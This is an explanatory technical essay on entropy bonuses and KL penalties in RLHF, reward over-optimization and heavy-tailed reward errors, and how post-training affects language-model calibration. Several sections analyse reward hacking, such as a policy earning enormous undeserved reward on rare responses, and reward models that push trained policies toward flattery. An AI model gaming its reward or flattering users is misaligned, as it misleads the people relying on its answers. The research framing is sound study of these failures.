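Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds the policy's entropy to the reward at every step:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t) + \eta\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the action and $\eta$ the weight on entropy. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that maximizing this objective also maximizes the worst case over a set of altered rewards. They imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then replaces the reward $r$ with another reward $\tilde r$. For $\eta = 1$ and any policy that gives every action some probability,

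$$\min_{\tilde r \in \mathcal{R}(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \tilde r(s_t,a_t)\right] = J(\pi).$$

The set $\mathcal{R}(\pi)$ contains the rewards that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \ln \sum_a e^{\,r(s_t,a) - \tilde r(s_t,a)}\right] \le \epsilon .$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is the adversary's budget. The amount used grows exponentially with how much the adversary lowers an action's reward, and raising another action's reward frees some of the budget. The limit applies to the average over the states the policy visits, so the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small ones in many.

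In one of Eysenbach and Levine's examples, action A earns 2 and action B earns 1. With a single decision and a budget of zero, the condition is $e^{2-\tilde r(A)} + e^{1-\tilde r(B)} \le 1$. The policy that maximizes reward plus entropy chooses A 73 per cent of the time. Its average reward is 1.73 and its entropy is 0.58 nats, so the theorem gives a worst case of 2.31.

| Policy | Average under the stated reward | Worst case, plain entropy | Worst case, KL to an even reference |
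|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| A 73%, B 27% | 1.73 | 2.31 | 1.62 |
| A 50%, B 50% | 1.50 | 2.19 | 1.50 |

The mixed policy has the best worst case, as the theorem predicts. But for the two mixed policies, the worst case is better than the average under the stated reward, which is surprising for a form of protection. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) explains why. Every term in the sum of exponentials is positive, so if the sum is at most one, the adversary can only raise rewards, and the original reward isn't in the set it can choose from. A policy with an entropy bonus is therefore robust to a reward that was too low, but the usual worry is that the reward was too high.

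Eysenbach and Levine also noticed that a larger entropy weight makes this set smaller, as if more entropy meant less robustness. Brekelmans and colleagues resolve both puzzles by measuring the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy instead of its entropy. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the condition for a single decision becomes

$$\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\, e^{[r(a)-\tilde r(a)]/\beta} \le 1 .$$

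The original reward now satisfies the condition, and a larger $\beta$ makes the set bigger. The last column of the table uses $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that chooses A and B equally often. The adversary's best move against the 73–27 policy is to lower A's reward from 2 to 1.62 and raise B's from 1 to 1.62. Each worst case is 0.69 lower than with plain entropy, so the ranking of the policies doesn't change. The penalty guarantees only that the policy's average reward under any $\tilde r$ in the set is at least its average under the original reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

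### When the environment changes

The theorem extends to changed dynamics, meaning that actions have different consequences from those in training. The proof treats a change in the probability of an outcome as a change in reward. To get the guarantee, developers have to train the policy on a more pessimistic reward,

$$\bar r = \tfrac{1}{T} \ln r + H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $r$ must be positive, and the last term is the entropy of the next state. The policy's worst total reward over a set of changed dynamics is then at least $T e^{J}$, with $J$ computed from $\bar r$. The budget that defines this set is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the episode.

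In Eysenbach and Levine's simulations, robots trained with an entropy bonus learned several ways to do a task. In a task where a robot had to put a peg in a hole, an adversary moved the hole by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and only the policy trained with the bonus still succeeded. Both policies failed when the shift was larger. Eysenbach and Levine stress that robustness requires a fairly large entropy weight.

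Their test of altered rewards is less informative. The worst-case reward for a policy is $r - \ln \pi$, and its average is the maximum-entropy objective, so the test mainly confirms that training worked.

A chatbot's dynamics are simple because each step just adds a token to the text. Changed dynamics matter more for agents, whose tools and websites may behave differently than in training. A varied policy could help an agent if some of its strategies still work, but the robot experiments don't show that a language model that varies its tokens also varies its strategies.

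### Which reward errors does the guarantee cover?

For language models, the guarantee is weakest where reward errors are likely to be common. Suppose a reward model wrongly adds one point to flattering answers and scores everything else correctly. This error isn't in the KL set, which includes overestimates only if underestimates elsewhere offset them.

The harm from this error depends on how often the reference model flatters. If flattering and honest answers otherwise earn the same reward, a one-point error in favour of flattery multiplies its odds by about 22,000 in the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference model flatters in 20 per cent of its answers, the trained policy flatters in 99.98 per cent. If the reference model flatters only once in a million answers, the trained policy does so about 2 per cent of the time. A KL penalty therefore protects mainly against overrated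 responses that the reference model almost never gives, and does little against overrated responses that are already common.

The number of phrasings does not change this result. If the policy has a hundred equally likely ways to flatter, its whole-response entropy is about 4.6 nats, and nearly every response still flatters. The theorem treats each response as a separate action, and the adversary must use some of its budget to lower each one's reward. A real reward error that depends on meaning can affect all hundred phrasings at once. To protect against it, the policy would have to spread its probability over different meanings.

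A plain entropy bonus can increase the harm from a wrong reward. Like MARA, it evens out probability across texts rather than meanings, so it favours flattery if flattery has more phrasings than honesty. It also favours nonsense, as it did when entropy bonuses failed for long reasoning. A KL penalty instead discourages text that is unlikely under the reference model. Such text differs from the text that people rated, so the reward model is more likely to be wrong about it.

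A policy can also stay close to its reference model without having high entropy. If supervised fine-tuning has already lowered the reference model's entropy, the KL penalty keeps the policy's entropy low too, while still protecting against unfamiliar text.

### Maximum-entropy RLHF in practice

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether an entropy bonus can replace the KL penalty. They trained two small open models, Pythia 1B and Pythia 2.8B, to summarize texts from the TL;DR dataset, using a reinforcement learning algorithm called RLOO. Some runs had a KL penalty. In others, they changed the reward for a summary $y$ of text $x$ to

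$$r(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|}\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

which pays the model for writing text that is improbable under its own policy. (Dividing by the length $|y|$ keeps long summaries from earning a larger bonus.) GPT-4o-mini then judged how often the trained model's summary was better than the dataset's reference summary.

| Model | Learning rate | Result with an entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
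| 1B | $10^{-6}$ | Over-optimized at every bonus weight |
| 1B | $10^{-7}$ | Reasonably good, but about the same with no bonus |
| 2.8B | $10^{-7}$ | Over-optimized, worse than before RLHF |
| 2.8B | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ | Over-optimized, worse than before RLHF |

Before RLHF, the 1B model won 30 to 35 per cent of the comparisons. Good runs with a KL penalty reached 50 to 55 per cent. At the lower learning rate, the 1B model also won about half of its comparisons without the entropy bonus, so the bonus doesn't explain its success. The 2.8B model did well with a KL penalty at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, but failed with the entropy bonus at the lower rate, which is one-twentieth of that.

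The entropy bonus declined and settled in the good runs but rose in the over-optimized ones, the opposite of what the insurance argument implies. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that entropy can make over-optimization worse. The rise could also be a result of over-optimization, since a policy that drifts into strange text may spread its probability over more possible next tokens. In either case, the higher entropy didn't prevent the failures.

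The policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew almost linearly in the runs with an entropy bonus. The 1B and 2.8B models ended with nearly the same divergence, but only the 2.8B model collapsed, so there was no single safe divergence. Cutting the clipping limit from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001, which limits each update much more tightly, didn't help the 2.8B model. The KL penalty was also sensitive to $\beta$. Çağatan and Akgün compared two KL runs that differed only in this setting, and one over-optimized.

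They then penalized entropy instead. This prevented over-optimization in the 1B model at the learning rate where the entropy bonus had failed. With the 2.8B model, the penalty either stopped learning or failed to prevent over-optimization.

An entropy-based method can work when the model doesn't write new responses during training. Çağatan and Akgün show that SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, follows from the maximum-entropy objective. The optimal policy under that objective is proportional to $e^{r/\eta}$, so a response's reward equals $\eta \ln \pi$ plus a constant. The constant cancels when the method compares two responses. SimPO divides each log-probability by the response's length and requires the preferred response to lead by a fixed margin. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed dataset and the margin partly substitute for a reference model.

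These experiments are a narrow test of the insurance argument because they used small models, one task and one automatic judge. The judge mostly scored summaries made by always picking the most likely token, so the results don't show whether sampling from a varied policy would spread the risk across users. The experiments also didn't measure whether the extra entropy was in the wording or the meaning. They do show that an entropy bonus can't simply replace a KL penalty.

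### When a KL penalty fails

KL penalties also have limits. Kwa and colleagues write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality of a response and $X$ is the error. The limits depend on how quickly large values of $X$ become rare under the reference model. The error is light-tailed if their probability falls at least exponentially, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential.

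If the error in the learned reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. For example, raising the total probability of responses with errors above a high threshold $t$ to $10/t$ adds at least 10 to the average learned reward. The table compares a light-tailed error, which exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, with a heavy-tailed error, which exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-\sqrt t}$.

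| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above it | KL, light tail (nats) | KL, heavy tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.01 |

With the light tail, the extra reward always requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the reference model. With the heavy tail, the required divergence shrinks towards zero. In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference model in all but one of every 100,000 responses, and that one receives an enormous, undeserved reward. True quality hardly improves. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The policy's entropy would hardly change either.

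The KL set leads to the same conclusion. An error $X$ belongs to this set only if the average of $e^{X/\beta}$ under the reference model is at most one. For a heavy-tailed error, that average is infinite at every $\beta$, so the set contains no such errors.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper bound, then true quality rises without limit as $\beta$ falls. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$, and because the error is independent, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of true quality.

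To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and its rewards roughly followed a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. A search for token sequences with extreme rewards found nothing useful to a reward hacker. Producing the best sequence found in 1 per cent of responses would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and the distribution of rewards is only indirect evidence about the distribution of errors.

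Light tails alone can't explain over-optimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward model's errors depend on a response's true quality. In one example, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on responses with quality between −1 and 1. These errors are often large enough that mediocre responses dominate the top scores. Selecting for higher rewards then stops improving quality, even though the reward model is right on average at every level of quality.

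Other researchers agree that tails matter but treat dependence between the goal and the error differently. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) assumes the two are independent and finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption and conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the error are light-tailed. That is hard to reconcile with Kwa and colleagues' example of mediocre responses, so whether dependence matters probably varies with the kind of dependence and how each paper defines failure.

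Kwa and colleagues prove that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist, but training may not find them. They think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow. The failure their theorem describes can't occur with a bounded reward, such as the right-or-wrong rewards of RLVR, although a faulty checker can still reward wrong answers. Bounding the reward can also do harm. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

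Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence. For an order $a$ above 1, it is

$$D_a(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{a-1}\ln \sum_y \pi(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{a-1}.$$

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio, so a huge increase in the probability of a rare response raises the Rényi divergence far more. For the heavy-tailed policies in the table, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 5.4 nats at the first threshold, 86 at the second and 977 at the third. This closes the loophole because the penalty now rises as the hacked responses become more extreme.

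Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence also limits the average reward for heavy tails of this kind. In their experiments, which included artificially heavy-tailed rewards and attacks with specially chosen tokens, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the learned reward closer to a trusted "gold" reward than a KL penalty did. The proof limits how far a policy can inflate its score, but it doesn't guarantee better responses. If a reward model mildly overrates a common habit such as flattery, training would still push the policy toward that habit.

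## Does losing entropy make a model overconfident?

A model that loses answer entropy becomes more confident, but it is overconfident only if its accuracy doesn't rise as much. Most studies find that post-training raises confidence more than accuracy. How much more depends on the training data, the task and how researchers measure confidence.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a share $p$ are right. For a multiple-choice question, confidence is usually the probability of the most likely letter. For free-text answers, researchers can sample many responses, group them by meaning and take the share of the largest group. Another measure, P(True), is the probability that the model gives to "true" when asked whether a particular answer is right. (A model can also state its confidence in words, which may not match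 any of these.)

The most common summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence, and average the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big| .$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first bin and zero in the second. The first bin holds 60% of the answers, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 = 0.09$.

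Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence is no help in telling which answers to trust. For example, the model might be right 70 per cent of the time and report a confidence of 0.7 for every answer. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, so values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

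Proper scoring rules don't have this loophole. They are penalties whose expected value is lowest when the reported probability equals the true one. Two common ones are the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. If an answer is right with probability $q$ and the model reports $p$, the expected penalties are

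$$\text{Brier: } (p-q)^2 + q(1-q), \qquad \text{log loss: } -q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p).$$

The expected Brier score and log loss are both lowest when the reported probability $p$ equals the true probability $q$. If $q$ is 0.7, reporting 0.97 instead of 0.70 raises the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.28 and the expected log loss from 0.61 to 1.07.

If one of two answers is right 70 per cent of the time, a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward scores highest by always giving that answer, so training pushes the answer's probability towards 1. Training on log loss would bring it to 0.7 instead.

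### Low entropy is not the same as overconfidence

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives two extreme cases which show that calibration and entropy are separate properties. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25 per cent, and is right a quarter of the time, has the maximum answer entropy and an ECE of zero. A model that always gives the right option a probability of 1 also has an ECE of zero, but its answer entropy is zero. On questions with a single right answer, a model that is always right should have no answer entropy.

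Suppose a model answers questions with two options. Its top answer has a probability of 0.70 and is right 70 per cent of the time. Training then raises that probability to 0.97.

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Answer entropy (nats) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 70% | 0.61 | 0 |
| After, with no gain in accuracy | 0.97 | 70% | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| After, with a matching gain | 0.97 | 97% | 0.13 | 0 |

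The last two models have the same entropy, but only one of them is overconfident. So the fall in answer entropy that Wu and colleagues measured after RLVR is hard to interpret without calibration figures. The models they tested also became more accurate, which justifies at least part of the fall. Kim and colleagues' results are more worrying, because answer entropy also fell on questions the base model almost never got right.

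### Why pretraining favours calibration

Pretraining minimizes log loss, so it rewards accurate probabilities for the next token. It is less obvious why it should also produce accurate probabilities for whole answers, since a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*.

Suppose that on some group of questions a base model puts 70 per cent of its probability on its top answer, counting all phrasings, but the answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. Scaling down every phrasing of that answer until the total is 60 per cent, and scaling up everything else, would lower the log loss by about 0.023 nats per question. More generally, let $c$ be the model's confidence and $a$ its accuracy on such a group. Multiplying the probability of every phrasing of the top answer by $e^{\tau}$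 and rescaling changes the average loss by

$$\ln\left(1-c+c\,e^{\tau}\right) - a\tau .$$

The slope of this expression at $\tau = 0$ is $c-a$. A small adjustment in the right direction therefore lowers the loss unless confidence and accuracy are equal, in which case no adjustment of this kind does. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this equivalence for any way of grouping responses into answers. They then assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds any such improvement the network can easily learn.

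The adjustment has to begin with the first token, so the network needs information about which answer it is likely to reach before it has written anything. It could plausibly have this information for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a problem that takes a page of algebra to solve. The theory therefore predicts good calibration when a base model answers directly. It makes no such prediction for answers that follow written-out reasoning, or for models trained on rewards.

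To test these predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 50 responses at a temperature of 1 and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. When base models reasoned before answering mathematics problems, they were underconfident. On school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples.

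To test the proposed mechanism in another experiment, the researchers added a small set of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models and trained those weights to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from the question alone. Models that learned this easily tended to be better calibrated. The test doesn't use the correct answers, so it could in principle detect poor calibration on questions that nobody has graded.

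A base model's calibration also depends on the format of the question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found that large base models were well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests when the prompt gave lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, and the largest model seemed biased against choosing that option. They also found that calibration improved with model size, while Nakkiran and colleagues found no link between a base model's accuracy and its calibration on direct answers. The two groups used different models, questions and measures of confidence.

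### Calibration after post-training

The first signs that post-training can harm calibration came from RLHF models. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported that their RLHF models appeared very poorly calibrated. In 2023, OpenAI measured GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The error was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it.

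Later models show larger losses. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU. They tested each post-trained model both with plain text and with its chat template, the formatting that marks the user's and assistant's turns.

| Model | Accuracy, base → chat (%) | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain text | ECE, post-trained, chat |
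|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 → 69.1 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 → 79.3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 → 73.0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 → 83.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 → 58.1 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 → 74.5 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

All six models became more accurate and less well calibrated. Most of the calibration loss appeared even without the chat template, so the formatting was not the main cause. The Brier scores also got worse for every model, even though a gain in accuracy would normally improve them. Gemma 3 4B was the extreme case. It had an ECE of 0.42 at 58 per cent accuracy, which means that its confidence was close to 100 per cent on almost every question, including those it got wrong. The larger model in each family lost less calibration than the smaller one.

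A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whose turn the answer appears in. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question and a proposed answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's. When the same answer appeared in the assistant's turn, P(True) was on average 16 percentage points higher and the ECE was about 0.10 higher. This fits Asvin G. and Lindsey's finding that chat models have lower entropy in the assistant's role. Developers can use the effect without retraining by presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it, then asking the model whether it is right. But three-quarters of the proposed answers in this test were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence across the board would have lowered the ECE. The lower ECE doesn't show that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

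### Which part of post-training does the damage?

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, while the version that also had DPO was clearly overconfident. Their theory predicts this, since supervised fine-tuning still minimizes log loss and DPO does not.

Xiao and colleagues also attribute overconfidence to preference training. They describe a "preference collapse", in which the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one more often than people do. The KL-regularized optimum shows the same exaggeration when β is small. They argue that this tendency to favour one option carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

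An earlier study reached almost the opposite conclusion. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), Zhu, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on example instructions and responses, then applied RLHF. Calibration got worse during fine-tuning, and in most runs it kept getting worse with each pass through the data. RLHF did not make it significantly worse, even after three passes.

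The fine-tuning data made a large difference to calibration. Alpaca, a set of responses generated by an OpenAI model, harmed calibration more than a set of conversations written by volunteers. Zhu and colleagues found that Alpaca's responses are more similar in meaning, and they attribute the greater harm to this repetition. Log loss favours calibration only on text like the training data, so a model that goes over a small, uniform dataset several times can become nearly certain of those responses without becoming more accurate on new questions. The narrow data behind the first loss of diversity in Olmo 3 may have had a similar effect on confidence, although Karouzos and colleagues didn't measure calibration.

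Zhu and colleagues' RLHF result is weaker evidence than it looks. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and their own fine-tuning experiments show that LoRA largely prevents calibration from deteriorating. The run also started from a model that fine-tuning had already made overconfident. The result shows that RLHF need not worsen such a model's calibration, but not that a well-calibrated model would stay well calibrated.

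Other exceptions suggest that the effect isn't universal. *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (2024) reports that ECE fell after alignment training for some combinations of model and task. It compares several ways of measuring a model's confidence, including the probability of the answer option's letter and the probability of its full text.

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to make Qwen3-8B overconfident by using GRPO to reward it for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language. Despite the paper's title, calibration did not collapse. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the ECE rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, well within the range of chance. The model had often corrected the planted answers before training, and 750 training steps with a fairly strong KL penalty may have been too few to change that.

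### When one temperature can repair a model

If overconfidence comes from logits that are too far apart, dividing them by a temperature above 1 can correct it. In the two-option example, a probability of 0.97 corresponds to a logit gap of $\ln(0.97/0.03) = 3.48$, and 0.70 corresponds to a gap of 0.85. Dividing the logits by 4.1 therefore restores a confidence of 0.70.

This works across all questions only if training has stretched every gap by about the same factor. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 90 per cent of the easy ones and 60 per cent of the hard ones right. The table compares two ways training could make the model overconfident without changing its answers.

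| Policy | Confidence, easy | Confidence, hard | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.165 |
| All logits multiplied by 4.1 | above 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.199 |
| The same, repaired with T = 4.1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.165 |
| All confidences pushed to 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.236 |
| The same, repaired with T = 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.188 |

In the last row, the temperature brings the ECE back to zero because average confidence now equals average accuracy. However, the model's confidence no longer distinguishes easy questions from hard ones, and no single temperature can restore that distinction. This loss shows up in the Brier score but not in the ECE.

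Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of their RLHF models on three different tests. Since the same value worked on all three, RLHF had apparently scaled up the logits by a similar factor throughout. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature cannot fix. Developers need to apply the correction only when they measure the model's confidence. They can still generate responses at the usual temperature, which avoids the nonsense that long texts tend to contain at 2.5.

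A single temperature also can't correct a model that is overconfident on some tasks and underconfident on others. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on competition-style problems. Raising the temperature to reduce the overconfidence would make the underconfidence worse.

Sahoo used matrix scaling, a more flexible correction that needs questions with known answers. It multiplies the logarithms of the four option probabilities by a fitted matrix and adds an offset for each option. Unlike a temperature, it can change which option comes first, for example by correcting a general preference for the letter A. Fitted on 200 questions, it cut ECE by 40 to 64 per cent on the remaining 800 and raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3.0 points. Sahoo argues that the sycophantic model kept some damage, because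 its corrected ECE was 0.042, compared with 0.037 for a neutrally fine-tuned model. But the starting model, before either fine-tuning, had a higher corrected ECE than both, at 0.060, so the difference is poor evidence of lasting harm.

Retraining can also improve calibration. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned preference-trained models on question-answering data with a log loss, which lowered ECE from 14–20 per cent to 2–7 per cent. When they fine-tuned further for accuracy, calibration got worse again, so they had to add a penalty on calibration error.

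They explain this trade-off with a threshold, the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model can reach, so any model above it is miscalibrated by definition. However, a program outside the model could remove the ECE on the model's top answers, without changing any of them, by reporting its average accuracy as the confidence of each one. The trade-off is therefore better understood as a limit of a given kind of fine-tuning than as a law about accurate models.

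### Does reasoning training make models overconfident?

RLVR rewards correct answers and does not penalize unjustified confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. The model was already post-trained, and they switched off its built-in reasoning mode. During training, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and came to vary much less between responses. The table gives the paper's averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

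| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 49.0 | 60.4 |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Positive calibration error | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that RLVR damages calibration, but the overall ECE improved because accuracy rose by 11 points. They base their conclusion on positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Under their formula, this error can't be larger than the ECE, but the value they report after training is. The published values must therefore be averages over the overconfident bins alone. Their increase shows that the typical gap between confidence and accuracy grew in those bins, but the model's total overconfidence may not have grown.

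AUROC gives clearer evidence of harm. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right response has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749, so the trained model's confidence was slightly worse at distinguishing right responses from wrong ones. Applying a single temperature to these confidence scores could not undo this, because it would leave their order unchanged.

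It is also unclear what these scores measure. Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of a response's token probabilities. For a 500-token response with a typical token probability of 0.98, that product is about 0.00004. Averages of 0.88 and 0.98 are plausible only if the scores are per-token averages or cover only the final answer. A per-token average would mostly reflect how predictable the wording is, and wording accounts for nearly all of a reasoning model's entropy. Sampling repeatedly and counting the final answers would test overconfidence more directly.

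The paper also gives a theoretical argument that accuracy and calibration conflict. If confident responses tend to be right, an update that favours right responses also favours confident ones. But an overconfident model needs to become less confident, so the two goals require conflicting changes to the weights. However, the argument treats accuracy as a fixed target for confidence, and raising accuracy also narrows the gap between the two, as the fall in ECE shows. Ma and colleagues avoid the conflict by having the model state its confidence separately and training that statement with its own reward.

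There is little public evidence either way for the largest commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed reports on nine recent model releases in 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. OpenAI's calibration figures for GPT-4 remain an exception. The review was meant to be illustrative, not exhaustive, and it predates the models released in the second half of 2026.

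### Entropy calibration

Calibration in the usual sense requires answers that are right or wrong, which stories and most conversations don't have. Entropy calibration replaces accuracy with human text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of its own outputs equals its log loss on text that people wrote:

$$H(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\left[-\ln \hat p(y)\right],$$

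where $\hat p$ is the model and $p^*$ the distribution of human text. The left side is the model's average surprise at its own writing, and the right side is its average surprise at people's writing.

Suppose people continue a sentence with one word 70 per cent of the time and with another 30 per cent. A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 has an entropy of 0.13 nats and a log loss of 1.07, so its entropy is far too low. At 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 and the log loss is 0.63, so the entropy is slightly too high. A model that matches people exactly has 0.61 for both, but a model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 also has equal values, at 0.69. As with ECE, a model can have no entropy calibration error and still be uninformative.

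Cao and colleagues measured base models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, as they continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs. The models' entropy started close to their log loss and then rose as the text went on, while their log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. They attribute the rise to accumulating errors, with each odd token making the next prediction less certain. Asvin G. and Lindsey saw no rise in their base model at a temperature of 1, so it may depend on the model or the text.

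Larger models hardly reduced this error for articles and stories, possibly because of how often rare words occur. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of generating a token that appeared only once in $m$ training tokens shrinks roughly as $m^{1/\alpha-1}$. For ordinary text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero. At an exponent of −0.1, cutting the error tenfold would require ten billion times as much data. The programs had an $\alpha$ of about 1.5, which gives an exponent of about −0.33, and their error shrank moderately as models grew.

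A base model can be well calibrated on short answers and still have too much entropy in long texts. Some of the entropy that post-training removes would therefore have made long responses incoherent. These results complicate the idea that a base model has the right amount of entropy before post-training.

But both corrections, instruction tuning and a lower sampling temperature, raised the log loss on human text as they reduced entropy, which means that the model gave less probability to some things people actually write. In the largest instruction-tuned models, the correction went too far, and entropy ended up below log loss.

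Cao and colleagues prove that a model's entropy can be lowered to match its log loss without raising the log loss, provided that another model can predict future entropy accurately. Their procedure adjusts each candidate token's probability according to how much entropy its continuations would have, so it can avoid tokens that lead to high-entropy text without suppressing every unlikely token. The procedure isn't practical, because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

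## Honest hedging: saying how sure you are

A model that always gives the same response can be honest about its uncertainty if the response mentions it. A commenter on the forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse* made this argument about text-davinci-002. If a user asks whether something is true and the model puts the probability at 80 per cent, the intended behaviour is to say "probably" every time. Saying "yes" in 80 per cent of samples and "no" in the rest would be sampling from possible worlds, which the user didn't ask for.

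The sampling policy has an answer entropy of 0.50 nats and the "probably" policy has none, but the user learns more from "probably" because a single flat yes or no gives no sign of doubt. If this argument holds, a model can lose all its answer entropy without becoming less honest.

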